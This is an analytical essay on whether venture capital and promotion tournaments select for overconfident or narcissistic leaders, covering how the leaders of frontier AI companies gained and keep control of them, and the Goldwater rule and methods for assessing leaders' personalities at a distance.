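Bold founders are a small minority at the start but a majority of the biggest successes, even though their strategies are no better on average. They are equally overrepresented among the worst failures, but journalists profile those less often. The last column shows that bold founders would still be heavily overrepresented among the biggest successes even if boldness did real harm to the typical company. Real venture outcomes are far more skewed than a bell curve, so the percentages are only illustrative.

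How bold a company's strategy is has only a loose connection to the founder's personality. Wang and colleagues' meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.18 between a chief executive's grandiose self-concept and the company's risk-taking. If narcissism is as weakly correlated with bold strategies, about 63% of bold founders will be in the more narcissistic half of all founders. Among founders whose outcomes are more than three standard deviations above average, the figure is about 58%, compared with 50% among all founders. This kind of selection could therefore make extreme risk-taking very common among famous founders, but narcissism only slightly more common than among founders in general.

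James March, an organisation theorist, described a similar process in a 1991 model. *A normative theory of luck* explains that winning against intense competition in that model requires excessive risk-taking, so the winners' success is better evidence of the risks they took than of superior strategy. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) describes another way success can mislead. In some markets, early success reinforces itself. If two equally good online marketplaces open in the same month, the one that happens to attract more sellers in its first week then attracts more buyers, who bring in more sellers. Extreme success is most likely in markets like this, where early luck can matter more than merit. The most successful founders may therefore be less able than some who did moderately well elsewhere, and need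 not have taken more risk.

Startups face repeated selection because investors decide at each funding round whether to keep supporting them. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

Success can also make people look like better forecasters than they are. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event such as a big hit can be a sign of poor judgment, because someone who expects every new product to be a hit will have predicted all the hits. A founder who ignored everyone's doubts and became a billionaire may have seen something that others missed, or he may habitually ignore doubts.

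### Do companies promote overconfident managers?

The same mechanism can work inside a company. Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, model how boards choose a chief executive from among their managers. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* describes this as a promotion tournament, in which overconfident managers underestimate risks, take more of them and sometimes get the best result by luck. If ten equally able managers compete on one year's results, and one has a spread of possible results 1.5 times as wide as the others', that manager comes first about 18% of the time, compared with 10% if they all took the same risks.

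In Goel and Thakor's model, promoting such a manager can be good for shareholders. Most managers are too cautious because they have more to lose from a failure than shareholders do, and some overconfidence corrects for that. Too much overconfidence is harmful because it leads chief executives to make bad investments and spend too little on finding out whether their plans will work. The board therefore fires chief executives who are much too timid or much too confident.

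*Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* tests some of these ideas and finds that overconfident chief executives disproportionately work and retire in innovative industries. This fits the model, but overconfident people may also prefer those industries. The model is also about overconfidence, not narcissism.

Goel and Thakor's managers answer to a board that can remove a chief executive whose confidence has become dangerous, but a founder who controls the board can stay. Broughman and Wansley report that about 30% of venture-backed companies now go public with unequal voting rights, compared with less than 10% in the 1990s and 2000s. Venture-backed founders may therefore be selected for overconfidence without a board that can later remove the worst cases.

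### Do investors like grandiose founders?

Survival alone would make narcissism only slightly more common among successful founders, so investors' preferences matter a good deal. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and Strebulaev, 2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists, and 47% called the founding team the most important factor in choosing investments. When asked what they wanted in a team, they most often mentioned ability and industry experience, and about half mentioned passion. But few investors would tell a researcher that they look for vanity, and they may not notice that it impresses them.

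Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) avoided this problem in *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*. They sent investors on the website AngelList emails about startups and randomly varied which facts each email showed. Investors responded more when they learned that the team had a strong background, but they did not respond significantly to information about the startup's sales or its existing backers. This is good evidence that the team matters to investors, but an email about where founders studied and worked reveals little about whether they are grandiose.

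Studies of pitches disagree about whether showing enthusiasm helps founders get funding. In *Entrepreneur Passion and Preparedness in Business Plan Presentations*, Chen, Yao and Kotha (2009) found that entrepreneurs' apparent preparedness affected venture capitalists' funding decisions, but their apparent passion did not. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2021) used software to analyse faces, voices and words in pitch videos. Startups with more positive pitches, meaning passionate and warm ones, were more likely to get funding, but among funded startups, those with more positive pitches performed worse. In an experiment, Hu and Ma found that such pitches work mainly by giving investors inaccurate beliefs about the company.

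So a good performance can mislead investors, and narcissists often make a good first impression. But a narcissist may be no warmer than anyone else, and warmth was part of what persuaded investors in the pitch videos Hu and Ma studied. Most venture capitalists also see far more of a founder than a single pitch before they invest, and narcissists' charm may fade in that time.

Studies of crowdfunding, in which many people each contribute a small amount online, have looked at narcissism more directly. *Narcissistic rhetoric and crowdfunding performance* (Anglin et al., 2018) examined the language of 1,863 campaigns and found that those with a moderate amount of narcissistic language did better than those with very little or a great deal. *"Fund me, I am fabulous!"* (Butticè and Rovelli, 2020) found that narcissistic entrepreneurs were less likely to succeed at crowdfunding. These results suggest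 that more grandiosity doesn't always bring in more money. But people who pay $50 towards a new gadget mostly want to receive it. A venture capitalist who needs a company to become 70 times as valuable may be much more attracted than they are to a founder's boast that he will transform the industry.

The terms investors offer may matter as much as their impressions. Founders accept low salaries, wait years for their money and let investors be paid first. Broughman and Wansley quote William Sahlman, a scholar of venture capital, who argued that entrepreneurs would be foolish to accept such terms if they were not truly confident in their abilities. Investors can therefore use the terms to screen out founders who doubt their own companies, but overconfident founders will accept them as readily as founders whose confidence is justified.

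None of these studies directly tested whether venture capitalists favor narcissistic founders. A direct test would measure narcissism in several hundred founders before they approached venture capitalists, then compare those who got funding with those who did not. McCarthy and colleagues found that venture-funded founders were less modest than employees, but didn't compare them with founders whom investors had rejected. Perhaps immodest people are more likely to start companies and investors have no preference.

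### Risk-taking and self-promotion are not callousness

Venture capitalists have a strong reason to want extreme outcomes because a few investments produce most of their returns, and survivorship makes people who took large risks more common among the most successful founders. The case that venture capital favours self-promoters is weaker, because it relies on studies of pitches and crowdfunding with mixed results. Neither argument shows that venture capital favours people who are willing to hurt others. A founder counted as bold in the survivorship table could be a kind person with an unproven battery design.

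Venture capital would select for callousness only if callousness made a company's results more variable or helped a founder raise money. Some of the strategies that Broughman and Wansley describe could reward a related trait, willingness to break rules. One is regulatory entrepreneurship, which they define as a business plan that depends on changing the law. They say that Uber defied local taxi regulations and Airbnb flouted rules on short-term rentals. The companies grew quickly and asked their customers to pressure politicians, and many governments then changed the rules. The companies sometimes argued that the laws did not apply to them. Aereo, a startup that let people watch broadcast television online, tried a similar approach, lost at the Supreme Court in June 2014 and was bankrupt by November.

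This approach suits a founder who isn't afraid of regulators. Levine and Rubinstein found that future entrepreneurs had broken more rules as teenagers, which suggests that such people may be common among founders. But breaking a taxi regulation because you think it protects an unfair monopoly and makes passengers worse off is very different from not caring whether people get hurt, although it may make a founder more comfortable acting first and seeking permission later.

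Callousness can also make it harder to build a company. In Babiak and colleagues' study, managers high in psychopathy were much worse team players and got poorer performance appraisals. A founder has to persuade talented people to leave safer jobs for shares that will probably be worthless, and may lose them to a competitor by treating them badly.

Investors have mixed incentives. They lose money when a founder cheats them, as the backers of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did, so they have reason to avoid people who are callous towards shareholders. But they also want other founders to see them as friendly. In August 2017 the venture firm Benchmark sued Travis Kalanick, who had resigned as Uber's chief executive that June, over his control of seats on the company's board. Some founders and investors then said they would be reluctant to work with Benchmark. Investors have less reason to worry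 about a founder who harms competitors, customers or the public, as long as the company keeps growing and avoids serious legal trouble. A power grab would mainly harm people who own no shares in the company, and investors ordinarily have little financial reason to screen for how a founder would treat those people.

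## How did the leaders of frontier AI companies reach and keep their positions?

The best-known leaders of frontier AI companies are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Research on founders and chief executives mostly covers people who raised venture capital or who run listed companies. These five reached their positions in more varied ways, so the findings fit some of them better than others.

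### Five careers

Zuckerberg is the closest to a typical venture-backed founder. He started Facebook, now Meta, at 19. Meta was already very rich and under his control when it began to build advanced models, so he didn't have to compete to lead an AI company. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, was also already running Tesla and SpaceX when he started xAI, which he later merged into SpaceX. Adrian Daub, a Stanford literary scholar quoted in Dagens PS, argues that both men became bosses before they were 25 and have hardly met anyone since who contradicts them. Both have had power for decades, long enough for it to have changed them if power does change people.

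Altman came from investing. He was president of Y Combinator, helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and has led it since 2019, according to HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman* (2026). In 2018 he began asking Microsoft for money. 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, says that several Microsoft executives agreed but Bill Gates objected, unimpressed by a program that played games and a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. Gates wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions about them, so OpenAI's researchers set out to train a larger language model to win him over. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

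Amodei was a senior research scientist at Google and then a vice president of research at OpenAI, which he left with six colleagues over disagreements about AI safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). They founded Anthropic in 2021, so he worked for other people until his late thirties. Venture capitalists helped fund the company, but no venture firm owns more than 5% of it, while Amazon owns nearly 15% and Google almost 14%, according to Under30CEO's *Anthropic IPO Prices Above Range in a Record Offering*.

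Hassabis is a scientist who co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He now runs part of a larger company, so studies of chief executives of listed companies don't describe his job well.

The argument that venture funds prefer extreme gambles also applies less well to these companies' largest backers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power and use AI models in their own products. They can profit from a partnership with an AI company even if its shares do badly, so they have less need for a founder who will risk everything.

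### Who could remove them?

| Leader | Who could dismiss him | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Holders of SpaceX's class B shares | Nobody; Musk owns most of these shares |
| Zuckerberg | Meta's board | Zuckerberg, through his votes |
| Amodei | Anthropic's board | A trust chooses four of seven directors, and the co-founders control the election of the rest |
| Altman | OpenAI's board | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose own board includes Altman |
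| Hassabis | Presumably the management of Alphabet, Google's parent | Alphabet's board |

Musk's position is the most secure. When SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, he was chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, and held more than 82% of the votes, according to Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). Shares with extra votes are common among technology founders, but boards can usually still dismiss the chief executive. Under the terms in SpaceX's filing, only holders of class B shares could remove Musk. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk described this as "not common" in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026). SpaceX argues in its prospectus that Musk has driven its growth and innovation.

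SpaceX's shareholders can't easily sue Elon Musk, because Texas law lets the company block lawsuits from shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock (Mint, *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*). Mint also quotes Musk saying in 2025 that he wanted enough control of Tesla to keep the company on course but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". Tesla has one vote per share, so other shareholders can in principle outvote him. That could change if Tesla merges with SpaceX. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) reports that both companies' boards have formed committees to explore a merger.

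Zuckerberg has just over 60% of Meta's votes and chairs its board. The directors could dismiss him, but he could replace the directors.

Amodei has much less power of his own. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, and his personal shares carry only 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven co-founders jointly own Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Any four of them can decide how to cast it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google are among the holders of a class of shares with almost no votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,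 Elon Musk*.

But the co-founders can't choose most of the board, because an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. If those four agreed to dismiss Amodei, and a simple majority was enough, the others couldn't stop them. How likely they are to do so depends on the trustees, and the co-founders helped select the first ones. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, also chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rules allows this.

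OpenAI's foundation appoints every director of the commercial company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Special voting rights give it this control, although it owned only 26% of the shares when the structure took effect in October 2025. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who would judge Altman for the foundation are largely those who run the company with him. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, notes that many of them joined after the board dismissed and reinstated him in 2023.

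Two foundation directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are now only non-voting observers on the company's board. Kolter chairs the foundation's safety committee, and Christiano joined in September 2026. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows the restructuring. This shows that the foundation can sometimes delay a product, but dismissing a chief executive is much harder. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing, and the group wants it to confirm that the foundation will keep its powers after it lists.

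Hassabis is probably the easiest to replace, because he runs one part of a company that other people control. Alphabet's founders have used shares with extra votes to fund decade-long bets, according to Tian (2026) in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*.

Legal rights don't settle who would win a dispute over a company's leadership, because a government that depends on the company may also have a large say. Nvidia, which makes AI chips but is not usually counted as a frontier AI company, is a recent example. Its founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, after disclosures that raised a national security question. Five days later, the chairman said the board did not intend to reinstate him. Dagens PS reports that Huang was back within another six days, after President Trump had publicly urged the board to rehire him. The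 board said that material from the US government showed he was not a security risk.

### Filters that ordinary founders don't face

Leading a frontier AI company has required some things that most startups don't, and these may favour certain traits. That is an inference, because nobody has compared these leaders with people who tried to build similar companies and failed.

Leaders who started early had to believe in very powerful AI when most people didn't. Amodei describes himself in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) as "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast". This requirement might favour people who are open to strange ideas and don't mind disagreeing with experts, as well as people who are overconfident.

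Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful will probably expect whoever controls it to become powerful too. That could lead people who want power to start an AI company, but also people who fear what others would do with it, and both might give the same reasons.

Leaders of frontier AI companies also have to raise and commit very large sums. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and investors bought another $107 billion of shares around its listing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, after earning $33 billion of revenue in nine months. A leader who signs such contracts must either tolerate great risk or be very confident in his forecasts. Raising the money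 should also favour outgoing, persuasive people, but Gates wanted to see a better model, which suggests that charm alone may not win over the largest investors. Musk and Zuckerberg had less need to persuade anyone, because they could draw on companies they already ran.

Leaders also have to recruit and keep a small number of researchers who could easily work elsewhere. OpenAI lost several of them together when Amodei left. The need to keep researchers probably works against callousness, as it does at other startups. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have stayed united for five years. That would be hard under a leader who treated them badly. But very high pay or an inspiring goal might keep researchers working for an unpleasant boss. Loyal staff can also make a leader harder to remove, as OpenAI's employees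 did in 2023 when they demanded Altman's return.

Some leaders also say they are motivated by safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when Anthropic went public, Amodei promised it would take as long as necessary to ensure its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Altman warned in September 2026 that AI could go very badly if it concentrated power in a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). If such statements are sincere, this filter favours people who care about harm to others. But such statements also help recruit staff and reassure governments, so a leader without that concern would have reason to make them too.

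Actions that sacrifice wealth or control are better evidence, and Anthropic's co-founders have taken both kinds. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, and they let a trust choose most of the board. Still, their joint 50.1% of the votes doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they own. Lichtenberg calculates that a co-founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and keep a say over that block of votes, so the pledge reveals more about their interest in money than about their interest in power.

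A safety motive can also lead someone to think that they personally should control the technology. In its filing, Anthropic calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The phrase could reflect the co-founders' high opinion of themselves, describe their experience fairly, or be a lawyer's way of justifying the share structure to investors.

### What journalists say about motives

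Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) interprets what drives three of these men, and VandeHei's *How to think about the AI gods* (2026) condenses that interpretation into a label for each. Amodei is the "survivalist", who thinks he is building something like the atomic bomb and must build it before reckless people do. Altman is the "seller", who has a gift for persuasion and an unshakable belief that larger models will keep improving. Hassabis is the "scientist", who wanted researchers and world leaders to develop AI carefully and now has to compete in a commercial race.

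These accounts can suggest what to look for. Amodei, for example, has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped start the American bomb project and then tried to restrain the bomb's use. The comparison fits a man who fears a technology, but it also fits one who trusts himself with it more than he trusts anyone else. The labels are VandeHei's summary of another journalist's impressions rather than measurements of narcissism, risk tolerance or any other trait, and nobody has tested whether a second reporter with the same notes would choose the same labels.

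### Five people are too few for statistics

We would learn little about whether frontier AI companies select for narcissism even from perfect personality tests of all five men. In the Stanford survey, directors rated 18% of chief executives as moderately or highly narcissistic. Suppose an equally good measure put exactly two of the five men in that group. The chance of this result would be about 18% if AI leaders were like other chief executives, and about 34% if such people were twice as common among AI leaders. The result would therefore favour the second possibility by less than two to one.

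Adding more leaders would help only a little, because there are few frontier AI companies and their leaders face different selection pressures. The heads of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, for instance, work under a different government and legal system.

The leaders of these companies may also change before AI becomes powerful enough to help anyone seize a state, and the person in charge by then may be someone whose character nobody is studying yet. Parekh (2026), writing in the newsletter *AI* and citing reporting by The Verge, says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has taken over much of its daily management while Altman remains chief executive. Anthropic has already set out in its filing how it will choose directors once most of its co-founders have gone.

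## Can a leader's personality be judged from a distance?

The leaders of AI companies are unlikely to publish personality test results, so people who want to judge their characters have to use assessment at a distance, which means judging someone's traits from public behaviour, speech, documents or informants, without examining them. Intelligence agencies have done this since the Second World War, and psychiatrists have argued since 1964 about whether it is ethical.

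### How the Goldwater rule arose

In July 1964 the Republican Party nominated Barry Goldwater, a conservative senator, for president. A week later a magazine called *Fact* asked 12,356 American psychiatrists whether he was psychologically fit for the job. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was unfit, 657 said he was fit and 571 said they didn't know enough about him. The magazine put the figure of 1,189 on its cover and printed 38 pages of comments, some of which called Goldwater "paranoid" or said he had a "Godlike self-image".

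The medical director of the American Psychiatric Association had warned the editor before publication that such answers were not valid without a thorough clinical examination, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Just under half of the psychiatrists who replied judged Goldwater unfit, and they made up fewer than one in ten of those the magazine asked. Some later accounts, such as Psychiatric Times' *The Goldwater Rule or Not, Our Country Needs Psychiatry*, wrongly claim that a majority did.

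Goldwater lost the election and sued for libel. In 1966 a jury awarded him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages, and higher courts let the verdict stand. In 1973 the association added what became known as the Goldwater rule to its code of ethics. Under the rule, psychiatrists may explain psychiatric matters to the public in general terms, but they may not offer a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have proper authorisation to speak.

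### What the rule covers now

The rule applies only to the association's members. Rebecca Brendel, a consultant to the association's ethics committee, told PsychiatryOnline that the rule does not apply to other groups. The American Psychoanalytic Association's code, for example, covers clinical practice but not public commentary.

In March 2017, two months after Donald Trump became president, the ethics committee issued an opinion that kept the rule's wording but interpreted "professional opinion" broadly. According to MDedge, the term now covers any opinion about someone's behaviour, speech or mood that draws on psychiatric training, even without a diagnosis. Psychiatrists may still speak as ordinary citizens when they criticise a politician. For example, a psychiatrist can say that a senator lied in a debate, but not that, in her professional opinion, his lies reveal grandiosity.

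Critics think this went too far. Allen Dyer, who helped write the original rule, has said that people now treat it as a gagging order, although it was meant as a principle to guide professional judgment. Bandy Lee quotes him in *Mental Health Experts Warned against the Dangers but were Silenced* to support her campaign against the association's position.

Sources disagree about the position of the American Psychological Association, the psychologists' separate organisation. *Experts debate Trump's mental health in US press* (McCarthy, 2017) reports that the association also considers it unethical to diagnose public figures from afar. *The Goldwater Rule* (Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam, 2018) says psychologists have no comparable rule. The association's ethics code falls between these two accounts. Under the code, psychologists should describe someone's psychological characteristics only after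 an examination adequate to support what they say. If an examination isn't practical despite reasonable efforts, they may still give an opinion, but they must explain how the missing information affects its reliability and validity, and limit their conclusions accordingly.

The Goldwater rule still stands in 2026, and some professionals openly defy it. In a statement published in IPPNW's *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026), 36 physicians and mental health professionals called for Trump's lawful removal on medical grounds. Trump has long rejected such claims, calling himself "a very stable genius" in 2018. MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026) reports that the signatories gave no diagnosis and thought the rule should be set aside temporarily. Leaving out a diagnosis doesn't satisfy the 2017 opinion,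 because they still presented their view as expert opinion.

### The arguments for and against

One argument for the rule is that remote judgments are often wrong. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA's Goldwater Rule Remains a Guiding Principle for Physician Members* (2017) points out that an examination includes ruling out physical causes. A leader who suddenly becomes irritable and reckless might have an overactive thyroid, which television footage won't reveal. A mistaken diagnosis can also harm someone who never agreed to an assessment and can't easily disprove it.

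Supporters also worry about psychiatry itself. The *Fact* survey embarrassed the profession, and careless diagnoses of unpopular politicians can stigmatise patients who have the same illness. Political feeling makes mistakes more likely, because a psychiatrist who detests a candidate will probably find symptoms easily. Allen Frances, who led the work on an earlier edition of the DSM, called efforts to diagnose Trump little more than "psychiatric name-calling", according to the psychology blog Discursive of Tunbridge Wells.

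Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam think the rule may have made sense decades ago but now rests on dubious science. People can manage the impression they make in a personal interview, which the rule's defenders treat as the best source of evidence. An executive who can charm investors for an hour can probably charm a psychiatrist too. He would find it much harder to fool everyone who has worked with him for ten years, or to keep up a false impression across a long public record. Lilienfeld and colleagues therefore argue that life records and reports from people who know the leader can be valid evidence. They think psychologists with suitable expertise may even have a "duty to inform" the public in select cases.

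Other critics add that psychiatrists already diagnose people they haven't met. Insurance companies pay clinicians to review patients' files, and expert witnesses give opinions on patients who have died by suicide. But these clinicians and witnesses usually have medical records, which outsiders seldom have for a politician or chief executive.

### Do raters agree, and are they right?

Interviews are fallible. In field trials for the DSM-5, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, and researchers measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that equals 0 when clinicians agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.54 for borderline personality disorder and only 0.28 for major depression.

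There is also good evidence that other people can judge a person's traits. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled many studies and found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance better than self-ratings did. But raters were generally more accurate when they knew the person well, so this supports asking an executive's colleagues more than watching his speeches.

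The evidence is less encouraging for personality disorders. Klonsky, Oltmanns and Turkheimer (2002) reviewed studies that compared people's own reports of their symptoms with reports from people who knew them, and found a typical correlation of about 0.36. We can't tell from this who was right, but a diagnosis could easily change with the source.

Remote raters sometimes agree rather well. The two psychologists who scored chief executives from video clips had an agreement score of 0.78. But raters who watch the same clips can make the same mistake. In April 2026 four psychiatrists wrote to congressional leaders that experts had found the dark triad in Trump "across dozens of independent assessments", according to Common Dreams' *'A Constitutional Emergency'*. Assessments based on the same speeches and news stories are not really independent, so dozens of them may add little to the first few.

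It is harder to tell whether raters are right, because hardly anyone has tested remote assessments of leaders against what the leaders did next. The biographer Michael D'Antonio argues in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *In Trump's wake, psychiatry is challenged* that the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 proved psychiatrists can reliably assess a leader from a distance, but one case can't establish that. We would also need to know how many leaders did nothing of the kind after psychiatrists judged them dangerous. Goldwater might have been one, but he never became president, and he returned to the Senate and served until 1987.

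So the case against the rule is fairly strong for traits if the raters have good informants. It is much weaker for diagnoses, and better accuracy wouldn't remove the problems of consent and partisanship.

### Hitler, Sadat and Saddam Hussein

Governments have had more reason than psychiatrists to accept these problems, because they can't ask a hostile leader to be examined. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a secret study of Adolf Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. Langer's team used Hitler's speeches and writings, films of rallies, medical reports and accounts from people who had met him (Dekleva, 2018, *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century*).

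Most of the study explained things Hitler had already done, often by speculating about his childhood. But Langer also listed several ways Hitler's life might end and called suicide the most plausible. Hitler killed himself in 1945. Langer may not have needed psychoanalysis to predict this, because his file showed that Hitler had threatened suicide before.

Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who joined the CIA in 1965, founded a unit that profiled foreign leaders in a similar way. President Carter used its best-known profiles, of Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, to prepare for their peace talks at Camp David. The success of the talks is weak evidence that the profiles were accurate, because Carter also had diplomats who knew both men, and both governments had their own reasons to make peace.

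In December 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, Post gave Congress a profile of Saddam Hussein. He expected Saddam to avoid a fight to the end if he had a way out, but to stop at nothing if cornered. The profile might help a negotiator, who could offer Saddam a way out. It is hard to score as a forecast, because Post could have explained either a withdrawal or a war by whether Saddam thought he had a way out.

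Dekleva, who has profiled many leaders, admits that some of Post's predictions were wrong and that nobody has tested such work with rigorous measures of outcomes. Bad information can also mislead a profiler. In 1993 CIA officials told members of Congress that Jean-Bertrand Aristide, Haiti's exiled president, had received psychiatric treatment at a hospital in Montreal. Aristide denied it, and journalists who contacted the hospital found no record of him.

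Some psychiatrists who defend the Goldwater rule accept profiles of foreign leaders because they think policymakers need a warning. The need may be greater than with domestic leaders, but the profiles are probably less accurate. Researchers developed many psychological tests for white Western men, and an analyst who doesn't know a leader's language or political culture can mistake ordinary good manners for a personality trait.

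### Scoring speeches and rating presidents

Academic researchers have tried to make profiling more systematic. Margaret Hermann, a political psychologist, scores leaders on seven traits, including distrust, need for power and self-confidence, by counting certain kinds of words in what they say. A leader's distrust score, for example, is the share of his references to outsiders that express suspicion. She prefers to use unrehearsed interview answers rather than speeches, which other people may have written.

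Counting words makes the scores consistent, but not necessarily valid. Hermann's measure of self-confidence relies partly on words like "I" and "my", which she counts only in certain contexts, such as when a leader presents himself as the person who made something happen. This may avoid the problem that Carey and colleagues found when they tried to link pronouns to narcissism, but somebody has to test whether it does.

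The psychologist David Winter scores speeches for three motives: power, achievement and affiliation (a wish for friendly relations). He found that American presidents whose first inaugural addresses had more power imagery were more likely to lead the country into war. Speechwriters draft these addresses, though presidents choose the writers and approve the text.

Most of this research explains past events. Hermann's early work compared the traits of 45 heads of government with foreign policies their countries had already adopted, and Winter already knew which presidents had gone to war. An exception is a pair of papers from 1991 in which Winter, Hermann and two colleagues profiled George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, made predictions and then compared them with events. The profiles suggested that both men would be cooperative. They did cooperate in ending the Cold War, but Bush also fought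 a war against Iraq. Two leaders are too few to show whether the method works, but the field needs tests of this kind.

Other researchers ask experts to rate presidents. *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2013) used ratings of 42 presidents by biographers and other specialists. Presidents with more grandiose narcissism ranked higher in presidential greatness and were more persuasive, but they also faced more impeachment resolutions and behaved unethically more often. All of these are explanations after the fact. The experts were told to describe each president as he was before taking office, but a biographer rating Richard Nixon already knew about Watergate, which could have affected the rating.

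### Applying this to technology executives

Technology executives leave a large public record, but much of it is scripted. Lawyers review what they say on earnings calls, and communications staff prepare them for interviews. A three-hour podcast is harder to script, though executives who are raising money still have a reason to sound certain about the future. Researchers who study CEOs usually use photographs and pay instead, but these measures also have problems.

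Former colleagues know more about a leader than outside observers do, but many have something to gain or lose. A cofounder who left after an argument may now run a competitor, while a loyal employee may own shares that would lose value if the founder looked unstable. Some have signed agreements that stop them from criticising the company. Former colleagues also know whether the company succeeded, which can affect what they remember of its founder.

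A commentary on Jensen Huang of Nvidia has most of these weaknesses. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that he resigned on 12 November 2026. He had admitted an affair, and news reports had linked him to a businesswoman whom US officials reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. City News Service's *Jensen Huang Quits Nvidia Days After Admitting Affair in Letter to Staff* quotes his letter, which said there was "no excuse for what I did". Attack of the Fanboy's *Jensen Huang has resigned as the CEO of Nvidia*, citing The Guardian, reports that he denied knowing of any ties between the woman and the Chinese government. Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* reports that the board had seen no reason to believe that any secrets were compromised.

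After the resignation, the neuropsychologist Ian Robertson, writing in The Irish Times, attributed Huang's conduct to the effect of power on the brain. He argued that success had shaped Huang's brain to focus on further goals and had probably inhibited its ability to consider risks. But Robertson cited no examination of Huang. He relied on research on groups, including a Dutch survey of more than 1,500 professionals in which people with more power were more likely to have been unfaithful. The survey can't show why any particular person had an affair. If 30% of powerful people and 20% of others had affairs, power would be linked to infidelity, but 70% of powerful people would still be faithful. Some well-known experiments on the effects of power have also failed to replicate.

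Robertson also pointed out that Huang had 50 or 60 people reporting directly to him, and took this as a sign that Huang delegated little. It could as easily mean that he delegated a lot, because nobody can closely supervise 60 people.

The commentary is stronger when it sticks to Huang's conduct, because readers can weigh accounts of what he did against each other without any theory about his brain. Robertson wrote that Huang had deceived his board about the relationship. Business Today's *Nvidia row* relays a Reuters report, based on two people familiar with the matter and internal correspondence, that he had misled several company leaders. Financial Express' *Inside Nvidia's Jensen Huang Ouster* reports that Huang had earlier described Nvidia's dealings with the woman's company as normal business.

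### Describing behaviour, rating a trait and diagnosing a disorder

Much of the dispute over the Goldwater rule comes from treating very different claims as if they needed the same evidence. Suppose a chief executive fires two safety managers within a week after they object to a product launch.

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description of behaviour | "He dismissed two managers within a week of their objections." | Documents or several witnesses, the dates, and his own explanation |
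| Rating of a trait | "He is more entitled than most chief executives." | A standard scale, several independent raters who know him well, conduct in many situations, and scores for other chief executives |
| Diagnosis of a disorder | "He has narcissistic personality disorder." | A clinical examination, his history, evidence of distress or impairment, and the exclusion of other causes; he must also consent before anyone makes it public |

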